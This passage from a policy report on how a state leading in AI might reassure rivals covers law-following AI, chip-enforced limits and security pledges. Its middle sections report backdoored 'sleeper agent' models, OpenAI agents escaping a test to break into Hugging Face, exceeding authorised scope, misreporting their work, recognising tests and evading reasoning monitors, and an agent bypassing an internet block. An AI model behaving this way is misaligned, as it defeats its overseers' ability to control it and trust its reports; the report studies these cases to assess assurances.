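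Developers also vary their models' refusals by customer. OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model to refuse harmful requests about hacking, while giving a group of testers access to its most advanced cyber capabilities. This access helps defenders, but a foreign official who got a refusal from the public version would learn nothing about the version an American agency might have.

### AI that obeys laws and treaties

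O'Keefe and colleagues argued in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, should refuse illegal orders in high-stakes settings such as government. An agent would be loyal to the officials it served, but only within the law. This is mainly an assurance to the public at home, because an official who wanted to spy on political opponents could not replace reluctant staff with AI agents.

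Maas and Olasunkanmi, in *Treaty-Following AI* (2025), applied the idea to agreements between states. Governments would agree on a treaty, and their AI agents would refuse actions that would violate it. Patell and Guest see their own proposal as similar, since an AI that followed the United Nations Charter would have to respect sovereignty.

The hard cases arise when governments disagree about what the law means. In 2011 the US government argued that its air strikes in Libya did not count as "hostilities" under the law that limits how long a president can fight without Congress's approval. It partly justified its 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear programme as the defence of another country. An AI agent that accepted its government's interpretation of the law would have helped with both operations. If it relied on its own interpretation instead, it would be overruling elected officials on a disputed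 question, and few governments would put such a system in charge of anything important.

Narrower rules would leave less to interpret. "Do not interfere with another country's nuclear command systems" is much easier to apply than "respect sovereignty", and it covers one of the acts a nuclear power fears most. But a dominant state could act against a rival in many other ways, so a treaty would need many such rules.

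### Hidden loyalties

A model could obey its published rules in every test and still have a hidden loyalty, meaning a secret tendency to serve someone other than the people it appears to work for. A developer might train a model to favour the company when advising a ministry, or to leave weaknesses in the software it writes for an army. An employee or a foreign spy might do the same without the developer's knowledge. Checks for hidden loyalties would reassure the governments and companies that buy AI, including the developer's own government, and would protect an honest developer.

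In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this hidden behaviour. A buyer who tested the model only with 2023 in the instructions would not have detected it.

A later experiment suggests that auditors need access to a model's weights and training data. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with this access succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. The result is encouraging for auditors with full access, although the teams knew there was probably something to find and nobody was actively trying to mislead them.

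A foreign buyer normally has as little access as the team that failed, so a serious check would require something like the neutral data centre described in the previous section. Even then, auditors could report only that they had found no hidden loyalty, and the buyer would have to judge how good they were at finding one.

### How far developers can vouch for their models

All these proposals assume that a developer can make a model behave as intended. Patell and Guest call this an unsolved problem, and OpenAI's experience with its Astra models in 2026 is evidence that they are right.

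OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. That summer, the company's agents had escaped a cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new test, based partly on that incident, of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it was authorised to do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, also tested Astra before the release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports how often models carried out unsanctioned "supply-chain attacks" (tampering with software that other people rely on). AISI simulated all the targets.

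| Model | Went beyond the authorised target in OpenAI's test | Completed an unsanctioned attack in AISI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | – | 0% (smaller set of tests) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 29.2% |

Astra did much better than Sol on OpenAI's measure, but more than four times worse on AISI's. The tests put models in different situations, so both results can be correct. AISI ran its tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and warned that Astra may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation. Still, Astra sometimes attacked when explicitly told that anything not listed was out of bounds. It sometimes wrote in its reasoning that an action was outside the permitted scope, then took it anyway on the grounds that it was harmless or not expressly forbidden.

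A test based on a past incident shows whether the developer has fixed the behaviour that caused it. The test gives much weaker evidence about situations the developer did not think of. A rival government worries about such a situation, in which a country with overwhelming power orders its AI to use that power.

The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse, and at the end of September OpenAI shelved its planned October release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation, or on reporting its work to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In internal tests, the model sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it sometimes continued tasks without asking permission, or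 used outside tools when this was unsafe.

The model had also become less "lazy", in that it gave up less often when a task became difficult. Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits. This is a problem for foreclosure guarantees, because customers pay for persistence, and a persistent system is more likely to treat a prohibition as an obstacle to get around. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI still planned to investigate why the model was worse at respecting limits than its predecessor.

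The episode also reflects well on OpenAI, which found the problem in its own tests and gave up a product launch because of it. A developer that does this is less likely to cause an accident. But a company that withholds a model because it cannot be sure the model will obey ordinary users also cannot guarantee that the model would refuse a president's orders.

On 17 November OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. OpenAI's safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates the model about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends. But the new model was more likely to leave out known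 obstacles when reporting on its work, showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

thezvi concludes that OpenAI is losing ground, because similar scores mean less when a model can tell that it is in a test. That is a reasonable inference, though the scores alone cannot show how the model behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it. For assurances the difficulty is worse than for ordinary safety, because a test of whether a model would refuse to help conquer a country has to be artificial. A model that recognises the test might refuse there and comply with a real order.

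OpenAI can now stop a misbehaving model faster. On 20 September an agent in training got round a block on internet access. The company's monitors detected this within 15 minutes, but about two and a half hours passed before the training run stopped, according to Mint. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report by IT之家 on the company's safety policy, describes a "control room" that OpenAI has since built, which can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This substantially improves protection against accidents, but it doesn't reassure a rival who fears deliberate use, because the people in the control room work for OpenAI.

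Whoever holds a model's weights can cheaply remove the refusals its developer trained into it, so even a perfectly reliable refusal would last only as long as the owner wanted. Patell and Guest point out that the United States would therefore have to show that a model had the right tendencies when inspectors tested it and that nobody had changed it since. It would also have to show that no other capable model existed, which raises the problem of undeclared data centres again.

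### Rules enforced by the chips

If an owner can alter a model, the limits could instead be built into the chips that run it. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are one proposal for doing this. In *Part III* of a series commissioned by ARIA, a British government research agency, Aarne and Petrie (2025) examine what it would take for rival countries to trust flexHEGs.

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) proposal adds two things to each AI chip. One is a guarantee processor, a small security chip that checks the AI chip's work against agreed rules and can block work that breaks them. It can also produce statements that outsiders can verify about what the AI chip has done or will be able to do. The other is a sealed enclosure around both chips, which disables the device if anyone tampers with it. Unlike an inspection, which can show past compliance, a flexHEG is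 meant to show that a data centre's chips cannot break the rules in future.

The rules would have to use things a chip can check, because it cannot determine whether research threatens China. For example, a chip might block its own use in training runs above a certain size, or in running models that had not passed an agreed set of tests, though the guarantee would then be only as good as the tests. Aarne and Petrie also discuss which promises between states such hardware could support, including promises about sovereignty and the balance of power.

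Parts of the technology exist. Manufacturers sell security chips and tamper-resistant cases, mostly for commercial purposes, and open-source projects such as OpenTitan are developing secure designs that anyone can examine. Aarne and Petrie think a basic version could spread fairly quickly, but they expect commercial designs to be too weak for rival states because chip companies rush out new products and their customers can't easily judge security. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that full flexHEGs might need "several years" of development.

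Rivals would also worry that the security chip's designer had left a backdoor. America's National Security Agency has long been suspected of deliberately weakening two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Aarne and Petrie suggest that countries could design the chip together and require a justification for every choice, which would make a hidden weakness harder to insert. If they could not cooperate that closely, each side could supply its own guarantee processor. Everything would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their results differed, so a hidden weakness in one would not be enough to compromise it. The two sides could even put one's sealed enclosure inside the other's. Aarne and Petrie suppose that duplication might raise the extra cost from 5% to 10%, which they do not consider prohibitive.

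The factories would need watching too. Representatives of each bloc would be on site, and independent laboratories would test the chips. Inspectors would also take a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand, and examine them in great detail. If the examination never missed a compromised device, the chance of catching at least one would depend on how many there were:

chance of detection = 1 − 0.999ⁿ, where n is the number of compromised devices

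Detection is almost certain with 10,000 compromised devices. The chance falls to 63% with 1,000 devices, about 10% with 100, and 0.1% with one.

How much this matters depends on what a cheat wants to do. Aarne and Petrie note that secretly training a powerful model would require many compromised chips, while breaking rules about how a finished model is used or modified would take only a few. Copying a powerful model out of the protected system might take just one, and the thief could then run it on ordinary chips that enforce no rules. So flexHEGs look much better suited to limiting which models countries train than what they do with those models afterwards. A leader that already had a dangerous model could offer less assurance through its chips than one that had not yet trained such a model.

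### When harmless research produces weapons

Even if a developer produced a model that refused to design weapons, and the chips kept anyone from changing it, a leader could use the model for science and turn the results into weapons without asking it for anything it would refuse. For example, better sensors for ocean research might help a navy find submarines. Patell and Guest conclude that a guarantee might have to cover every technology that AI helps to create, as well as the AI itself. This could block a great deal of useful research and remove much of the reason for building the system.

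OpenAI has encountered a smaller version of this problem. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains how outsiders can train a model on another model's answers, a technique called distillation. The new model can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards. It might learn skills useful for attack even from harmless answers about programming and computer defence. Refusals therefore control what a model does directly, but have little effect on what people can build from the answers it does give.

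OpenAI has made it much harder for outsiders to extract its models' private reasoning, which is especially valuable for distillation. In its own test, the success rate of such attacks fell from 54% against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. But these protections don't limit how a developer uses its own models, which is what a rival worried about the leading developer fears.

### Weapons that fire only in defence

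The leader could instead put limits on the weapons. In 1987 the engineer Eric Drexler described "active shields", weapons with built-in constraints that prevent or limit their use for attack. An active shield would sense its surroundings and fire only in response to aggression. Patell and Guest use the idea to rule out a first strike, by which they mean a surprise attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation. This would reassure the rival because the leader's arsenal could not start a war.

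Permissive action links, the locks that stop anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authorisation, are a partial precedent. They show that armed forces will accept technical limits on important weapons. But they protect a government against rogue officers, and the government keeps the codes, whereas an active shield would have to restrain the government itself.

For this to work, the rival would have to be confident that the weapons really were active shields, that the leader could not remove their constraints, and that it was not building unconstrained replacements. Active shields would also have to make up a large enough part of the leader's arsenal, or the leader could attack with its other weapons.

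Even real active shields, used purely for defence, could help an attacker. If the leader struck first with ordinary missiles, its shield would make the attack safer by shooting down the retaliation. The superpowers limited missile defences in 1972 largely for this reason. A leader that added active shields to its existing forces could therefore frighten its rivals more than if it had built none. To reassure them, it would also have to give up most of its ability to attack, including weapons it relies on to deter others.

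The weapon would also need to tell reliably whether an attack was under way. Its owner might fake signs of an attack to use it for a first strike, or an enemy might hide a real attack so that the weapon stayed locked. Modern AI is easy to fool with inputs designed for the purpose, and states have strong reasons to try. Patell and Guest expect each side to argue in negotiations for firing conditions that it secretly knew how to fake.

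They are more hopeful about simpler constraints such as geofencing, which disables a weapon inside or outside certain areas and only requires it to detect its own location. Their example is an American Minuteman III nuclear missile that would disable itself on entering an adversary's airspace. This would reassure an adversary such as Russia, but it would also prevent the missile from being used to retaliate, so the United States would lose its deterrent. Geofencing makes more sense for weapons meant to defend a country's own territory, such as interceptors or short-range drones, because it removes little of their defensive value.

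### Assets that lock themselves after a first strike

Automatic degradation would leave the leader able to attack, but if sensors detected that it had carried out a first strike, some of its most important assets would lock or destroy themselves. Patell and Guest give the simple example of a switch that cuts the power to crucial military data centres. They add that rivals may already have a cruder version, because foreign hackers such as the Volt Typhoon group have got into American infrastructure.

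Automatic degradation acts as a penalty, because the leader could still strike first but would damage its own assets by doing so. Unlike the penalties discussed earlier, it would not depend on voters or allies being willing to punish the leader, and it would grow with the leader's power if the assets at risk were the leader's own AI systems. This makes it one of the few penalties that could still work despite the power-shift problem.

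The same feature makes mistakes very damaging. A mechanism with a 1% chance of triggering by accident each year would have an 18% chance of doing so at least once in 20 years. An enemy might also trigger automatic degradation on purpose by faking the signs of an American first strike. To defeat an active shield, it would instead have to hide the signs of a real attack, perhaps by jamming a signal. Patell and Guest think forging a properly authenticated message could be harder than jamming one. But where the mechanism relies on physical sensors such as radar or seismometers, creating a false alarm may be easier than hiding a real event.

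The assets could lock for a limited time instead of destroying themselves, which would make a false alarm less disastrous but reduce the penalty. The governments could also let a trusted body cancel the lock, but a dominant leader might then take over or intimidate that body.

The closest precedent is the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Any party could notify the United Nations Security Council of a serious violation, and sanctions would then return automatically unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions formally returned a month later, but Russia and China rejected the result as invalid. So even an automatic penalty still needed governments to carry it out. A switch wired to a data centre would avoid this problem, but the government that owned the data centre would have years to look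 for a way to disconnect it.

### Limits that outlast the system

A leader could escape any of these limits by building new systems without them. This may happen unintentionally, because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has publicly released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's safety report, as quoted by thezvi, warns that a model could corrupt the research behind future models, for example by altering test results or producing unsuitable training data, and that the damage might look like ordinary work.

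Patell and Guest consider a guarantee in which each AI system would refuse to help build a successor unless the successor had the same limits, including this refusal. If each new generation had a 95% chance of preserving the limits, they would have about a 60% chance of lasting ten generations. Developers that released a new version every few months would go through ten generations within a few years. The 95% figure may also be too high, since OpenAI could not stop its model's respect for limits from declining between one version and the next.

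Similarly, the leader's assets could lock themselves if anyone detected the leader building AI without the automatic lock. This would discourage it from building such replacements, but would again depend on inspectors finding undeclared projects.

If a developer did learn to make limits permanent, that would create a new danger. Safety researchers generally want people to be able to correct an AI system whose goals turn out to be wrong, and a self-perpetuating guarantee would be designed to prevent this. The same technique could entrench badly chosen or malicious rules. A rule that permanently protected every state's sovereignty, for instance, might also stop AI from helping anyone intervene against a government that was massacring its own people. A ruler could use the technique to make every future AI system loyal to the regime.

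Governments therefore have to choose who can change the rules. The rules are no guarantee if the leader can change them alone, but mistakes are permanent if nobody can change them. Aarne and Petrie discuss rules that governments could update. A set of approvers would have to agree to each change, and a basic set of rules would apply if they could not agree. If China were an approver, the United States could not remove a rule protecting China without China's consent. But the United States would also need that consent to correct a rule that had stopped working, and China could demand something in return.

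## Security guarantees between states

A state that leads in AI could also make promises directly to other governments, as nuclear powers have done for decades. It might promise not to get too far ahead, or it might keep its lead and promise to respect other states' sovereignty, perhaps by leaving their nuclear deterrents intact or deploying only defensive weapons. It might also pledge not to attack a rival's AI programme, or offer protection to states that do without the most advanced AI. In this section, "leader" means the leading state and "laggard" means a state that has fallen behind it.

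### What each promise would cost

Aarne and Petrie describe seven ways to guarantee a balance of power and two ways to guarantee sovereignty. Some of these guarantees would rely on the tamper-resistant chips described in the previous section. The table adapts their analysis and lists the two sovereignty guarantees at the bottom.

| The leader accepts | Cost to the leader | Where the laggard is exposed |
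|---|---|---|
| Limits on the size of its models, their training data or the computation used | It can no longer outspend others on training | Algorithms keep improving, and a leader with more chips can run more AI researchers to improve them |
| A limit on all its data-centre computing | It loses civilian uses of the chips too | The leader may use its chips more efficiently |
| A limit on how capable its models are in tests | It gives up having the most capable AI | The leader may fool the tests, or run equally capable models on a larger scale |
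| A duty to share its best models | It gives away its lead, perhaps for a fee | The leader may stall, since chips can hardly enforce sharing without a trusted third party |
| A veto for rivals over its AI computing | Rivals can halt its work | The leader may find a way around the veto |
| One international project for all frontier AI | It gives up its national programme | A member may run a secret project outside it |
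| A limit on military forces at about today's size | It cannot build a vast fleet of drones, for example | AI may improve hacking, strategy or persuasion without any new weapons |
| A ban on technology that undermines nuclear deterrents | It gives up advanced missile defence, for example | Nobody can list all such technologies in advance |
| A ban on powerful offensive weapons, apart from nuclear ones | It gives up many ways of attacking | Attack and defence are hard to tell apart |

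The leader would much rather guarantee sovereignty, because it could then keep most of the benefits of its AI. But the laggard has good reason to hold out for a balance of power. Suppose it lets the leader race ahead in return for a ban on every technology now known to threaten nuclear forces. Some years later, the leader's AI may invent another such technology that nobody thought to ban. Aarne and Petrie point out that the laggard would by then be at a massive economic and technological disadvantage. It would still have its nuclear weapons, but its bargaining position would be much weaker than at the start.

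Powell's work on shifting power supports the laggard's preference for a limit on the leader's growth over a promise to respect its sovereignty. A limit slows the shift in power, and the laggard can check every year whether the leader is keeping to it. A promise to respect sovereignty is only really tested once the leader can break it safely. But a state that expects to win would give up a great deal by accepting a limit, and the two sides would also have to agree on which balance to preserve. China would probably refuse to make America's present lead in chips permanent, and the United States would probably refuse parity.

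A promise to leave nuclear deterrents intact does not protect countries such as Indonesia that have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally. A ban on offensive weapons would cover them too, but governments would argue about what counts as offensive. For example, an army that destroys an enemy's missile launchers during a war may be defending itself. Aarne and Petrie hope that at least conquest would be clearly prohibited.

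Checking that nobody in a country was developing a forbidden technology would eventually require monitoring its entire research system. Aarne and Petrie think this might be less impractical than it sounds if AI systems running on verified chips came to do most of the research, but it would still be very intrusive.

### Promises to states without nuclear weapons

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries agreed never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they wanted a promise that nobody would use such weapons against them. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain made such declarations in 1978, and all five recognised nuclear powers did so in April 1995, a month before the treaty's members extended it indefinitely. Every declaration but China's excluded countries that joined a nuclear power in an attack.

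Only the nuclear powers' reputations stood behind these declarations. The nuclear powers have accepted legally binding versions only in protocols to treaties that create regional nuclear-weapon-free zones. They can also rewrite their declarations. In 2010 President Obama restricted the American declaration to countries that were meeting their non-proliferation obligations, which left the United States to judge which countries qualified.

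No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so nobody has broken the promise. But the United States fought North Vietnam for years without using nuclear weapons before it had made any such promise, and whatever held it back then may explain its restraint since. The promise also covers only nuclear weapons. The United States used conventional bombs when it attacked Iran, a member of the treaty, in 2025. Similarly, a leader could keep a pledge never to use AI against nuclear command systems and still ruin a country by other means.

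Ukraine received a broader promise in the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994. Russia, the United States and Britain pledged to respect its borders and to refrain from force and economic coercion against it. They also promised to take the matter to the United Nations Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons. Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and sent Russia about 1,900 strategic warheads left over from the Soviet Union, the last of them in 1996.

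The Budapest Memorandum included no penalties. American negotiators insisted on the word "assurances" because "guarantees" might have implied a duty to defend Ukraine, like the duty the United States has to its NATO allies. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and did not attend the consultations Ukraine requested under the memorandum. It launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

The Budapest Memorandum does not prove, as people often claim, that a state should never give up its nuclear weapons. Moscow controlled the launch codes, and Ukraine would have needed time and money to turn the missiles into a deterrent of its own. The United States and Britain did not break their word, since they had never promised to fight. But the case does illustrate the power-shift problem. Russia was poor and disorganised when it signed, and far stronger twenty years later. Ukraine gave up its leverage within two years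 in return for a promise that had to last indefinitely. A state that agreed to do without advanced AI would be in a similar position, and would fall further behind each year.

### Libya and Iran

Gaddafi decided to disarm in December 2003 after months of secret talks with the United States and Britain. The two governments assured him that they would not press for regime change, and disarming also offered the prospect of trade and normal relations. No treaty bound either government. For several years both acted as he had hoped, and by 2006 the United States had lifted most sanctions and restored full diplomatic relations. In 2011 Libyans rose against him, the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, and American and British aircraft helped the rebels overthrow him.

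The assurance may have been sincere when Gaddafi received it. Both governments had since changed hands, and nobody in 2003 was planning for an uprising eight years later. But the recipient of such a promise cares whether it will last, and this one failed because leaders and circumstances changed, which is the type-shift problem. We do not know that a nuclear programme would have saved Gaddafi, since Libya had been far from having a bomb, but North Korea's foreign ministry publicly drew the lesson that it would have.

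Iran nevertheless made a deal in 2015, less than four years after Gaddafi's death. It accepted closer inspection and limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief from the United States and five other powers. If Iran cheated, the snapback clause described earlier would bring back United Nations sanctions.

Iran had nothing comparable to use against the United States. President Obama had made the deal without asking the Senate to ratify it as a treaty, and President Trump withdrew in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. He restored American sanctions, including penalties for foreign companies that traded with Iran. European governments stayed in the deal but could not replace the lost trade. Iran's only real remedy was to stop complying. It began to do so in 2019, which gave the Europeans grounds to trigger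 the snapback in 2025. The United States had tried to trigger it in 2020, after leaving the deal, but thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members objected.

The American withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal is not evidence against verification, because the inspections worked. A ratified treaty might not have survived either, since the United States left the treaty on missile defences in 2002 by giving six months' notice. An AI agreement needs to penalise violations by either side. If the United States and China agreed to limit their AI and only China's violations brought an automatic penalty, China would have as little protection from a change of American president as Iran had.

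### The assurance dilemma

The governments that made promises to Libya and Iran were also threatening them. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025) studies such cases. The political scientist Reid Pauly developed its central idea in an earlier article on Iran, *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024). Governments that want their threats to succeed usually try to make them more frightening. Pauly argues that this can make it harder for the target to believe that complying will spare it, a trade-off he calls the assurance dilemma.

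The reasoning can be written as a condition. The target should give in only if

(q − p) × P > V

where q is its chance of punishment if it defies the demand, p is its chance of punishment if it complies, P is its loss from the punishment, and V is the value of what it would have to give up. Suppose P is 100 and V is 40. If the target expects punishment with a chance of 90% for defiance and 40% for compliance, giving in saves it 50 and costs it 40, so it gives in. Now the other side moves bombers into range and its politicians call for the target's overthrow. The chance of punishment for defiance rises to 100%, but the chance of punishment for compliance rises to 70%. Giving in now saves only 30, so the target defies a threat that it believes completely.

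Pauly gives this as one reason powerful states are so bad at coercion. American threats have succeeded between 18% and 31% of the time, depending on the count. He also found that American national security strategies published since 1987 contain, on average, thirteen times as many threats as assurances.

A target may expect punishment after it complies for several reasons:

- The other side may have several demands and use the same punishment for all of them. South Africa's leaders expected no relief from giving up their nuclear programme in the 1980s, because they would still face sanctions over apartheid.
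- Another country may attack anyway. Iran had to consider Israel, which was not a party to the talks.
- The target may reveal new offences by admitting to old ones. Iraq tended to admit only what it thought its enemies already knew.

By the late 1990s Saddam Hussein had concluded that nothing he did would end the sanctions on Iraq. He told his advisers that they could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors".

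Governments can address each of these fears. American and British officials shared with Libya some of what they had learned by penetrating the black-market network that supplied it, so that Gaddafi knew a confession would reveal little new to them. The Obama administration confined its talks with Iran to the nuclear programme, leaving out missiles and foreign policy, and separated the sanctions for each issue. It also worked on legislation to limit how far Congress could interfere with sanctions relief. Pauly finds that Iran began negotiating only after the danger of an Israeli attack had receded, which is hard to explain if threats alone bring concessions.

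The evidence comes from four countries accused of seeking nuclear weapons, and it is mixed. Iran scaled back its weapons work after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, although nobody had tried to reassure it, and moved some of the work into forms it could more easily deny. Pauly's explanation is that a target will accept a larger risk of undeserved punishment when the punishment for defiance is severe enough. In the formula, a large P makes up for a small gap between q and p. Libya shows that an assurance can be convincing enough to close a deal and still fail.

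Pauly sets aside ordinary reassurance between rivals, in which a state says it means no harm without making a threat. His dilemma therefore doesn't cover every promise of restraint by a leader in AI, but it does cover the deterrence by sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues propose. Suppose China planted malicious software in American data centres to show that it could stop a bid for dominance. The threat would be easy to believe, but the software would still be there after the United States had stopped, and Washington would have only China's word that it would stay dormant.

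A country leading in AI that used threats to make a laggard forgo advanced AI would have trouble convincing the laggard that it would get relief if it complied. The United States and China, for example, also have disputes over Taiwan, trade and chip exports. If Washington used export controls as leverage in all of these disputes, Beijing would have little reason to expect relief in return for a concession on AI alone.

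### Pledges not to attack AI programmes

Mazarr wants the United States and China to give up the threat of sabotage. Under his proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, they would formally commit not to pre-empt each other's progress in AI. The United States would adopt this as official doctrine and be open about its military posture. It would also limit its use of new AI capabilities to avoid appearing intent on subjugating anyone, and might cooperate with China against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

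Mazarr concedes that trust is too low for pledges to be enough. He would add better intelligence about other countries' AI and about accidents and misuse, so that governments could tell who was behind an attack. The United States would keep investing so that it never fell decisively behind. It would also protect its data centres, power grids and wider society well enough to survive an attack and retaliate. He regards this protection as the centre of the strategy.

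India and Pakistan made a comparable pledge in 1988, when they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations. Since 1992 they have exchanged lists of these installations every January, including in years when their armies fought. So bitter rivals can agree not to attack specific sites. But neither country expected the other to gain permanent dominance from its reactors, and a government that expected a rival to gain it from a data centre would have a much stronger reason to break its word.

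In Powell's model, the state that is losing power attacks, so the laggard's pledge not to attack matters most. Its main weakness is that it is least believable when the leader is close to dominance. The leader's pledge may be more useful, because a laggard that expects its programme to survive can still hope to catch up and has less reason to strike now.

Two other parts of the proposal could work against the pledge. A spy who can read a laboratory's files may also be able to corrupt them, and the laboratory can't easily tell which an intruder intends. If both countries also invest to avoid falling behind, each will see the other racing. Mazarr asks only that the United States avoid a decisive disadvantage, which is compatible with rough parity. Qian's interviews in Washington suggest American policymakers want considerably more than that.

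*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience first. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, without trying to win the race or slow it down. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter the new military capabilities AI gives its adversaries. This would give it more choices later, whoever reached artificial general intelligence first.

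Resilience has the great advantage of requiring no trust. It can prevent an attack in two ways, both of which follow from the threshold c/V described earlier. If American data centres are harder to destroy, a Chinese attack is less likely to succeed, so China will tolerate more risk before it tries one. If Chinese society could better withstand American AI, China would have less to lose by waiting. Halving V from 100 to 50 while c stays at 20 would raise the risk it tolerates from 20% to 40%. The United States can achieve only the first effect by protecting itself, and its measures to counter Chinese weapons may frighten China, as missile defences frightened the superpowers.

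### Making an American promise harder to break

If one person can cancel a promise, it is only as reliable as that person. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could strengthen a promise of restraint by changing who has to approve an attack.

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents often start smaller operations without seeking its approval. Under the War Powers Resolution, they must report to Congress within 48 hours and normally stop within 60 days unless Congress approves. Patell and Guest propose that Congress pass a law requiring the president to consult it before using force against another state. A stronger version would require its consent.

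The wording of a rule can determine whether it covers attacks by AI systems. A 2014 bill would have required consultation before a "significant armed conflict", defined partly as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack by AI systems could involve no soldiers and end within hours, which would put it outside that part of the definition.

A president could also attack in secret. American law normally requires the president to notify the congressional intelligence committees before a covert action begins. In extraordinary circumstances, the president can limit notice to eight senior members of Congress, and can renew this limit after 180 days. The president can even act first and explain later "in a timely fashion", a phrase that Congress and the White House have interpreted differently. Patell and Guest would set a fixed deadline for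 that explanation and forbid renewing the limit.

Some proposed assurances concern secret weapons. The Pentagon protects its most sensitive projects as Special Access Programs, and the defence secretary can "waive" the usual reporting so that only a few members of Congress and their staff learn of a project. The Pentagon could rule out such waivers for weapons derived from AI and declare that it would use these weapons only in response to aggression. The president could adopt a general policy against first strikes and appoint people who have a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty.

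These measures would help a little with the type-shift problem, because more people would have to become aggressive before an attack could go ahead. If there were a 10% chance that a future president wanted to dominate China and, independently, a 30% chance that Congress would agree, the chance of both would be 3%. But the two are far from independent, because the same party may control the presidency and Congress, and a crisis that made the president more aggressive would probably have the same effect on Congress.

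Chinese officials would have other doubts. They could read the new laws, but they could not see whether a president was obeying rules about secret briefings, and a later Congress could repeal the laws. Patell and Guest point out that rules for AI-derived weapons might lead rivals to think the United States was about to acquire them. They think this risk is probably worth taking, since a rule about a new weapon is weak evidence of a decisive advantage.

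### Restraint as a grand strategy

"Restraint" also has an older meaning in American foreign policy, which is easy to confuse with this report's. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, by Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen, makes the case for restraint as a grand strategy, a state's overall theory of how to make itself secure. Under this strategy, the United States would fight fewer wars, avoid alliances that might draw it into war, and concentrate on its economy. Because nuclear weapons and geography already protect it, it would worry about China's AI only if the gap became large enough to threaten the American homeland.

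A country could follow this advice fully without offering its rivals any assurance. Lonergan and Jensen favour looser regulation and heavy investment in AI at home, which could increase the American lead, and they expect that drones could replace soldiers without reducing combat power. The United States could also keep bases all over the world and still show restraint in Patell and Guest's sense, if it credibly ruled out threatening another country's survival. The two approaches overlap in places, since China might be less afraid of a country that had withdrawn forces from Asia and relied less on trade restrictions, but China would still have to consider what that country would do with overwhelming power.

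### The US-China dialogue of 2026

The American and Chinese governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. 24 Chasa's *Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева*, a Bulgarian report based on Chinese radio, describes an exchange of views on technological risks and global governance, and says China objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. That November, presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They set up no way to verify this, but their statement addressed a specific use of AI that both countries had reason to fear.

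The next attempt came in September 2026, when the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. According to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*, Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of national security incidents involving AI. The American side said export controls were not on the agenda. Chinese officials had earlier dismissed as "fear-mongering" calls by American technology leaders to slow AI development, and Bessent had recently warned that there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won the AI race.

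Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later, and their governments agreed to create a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both official texts appear in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The two names may therefore mean the same thing, but the governments would have to settle this before they could promise each other anything about superintelligence in the stricter sense. China's government called the dialogue an "important pathway" for AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’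 for advancing AI* (2026).

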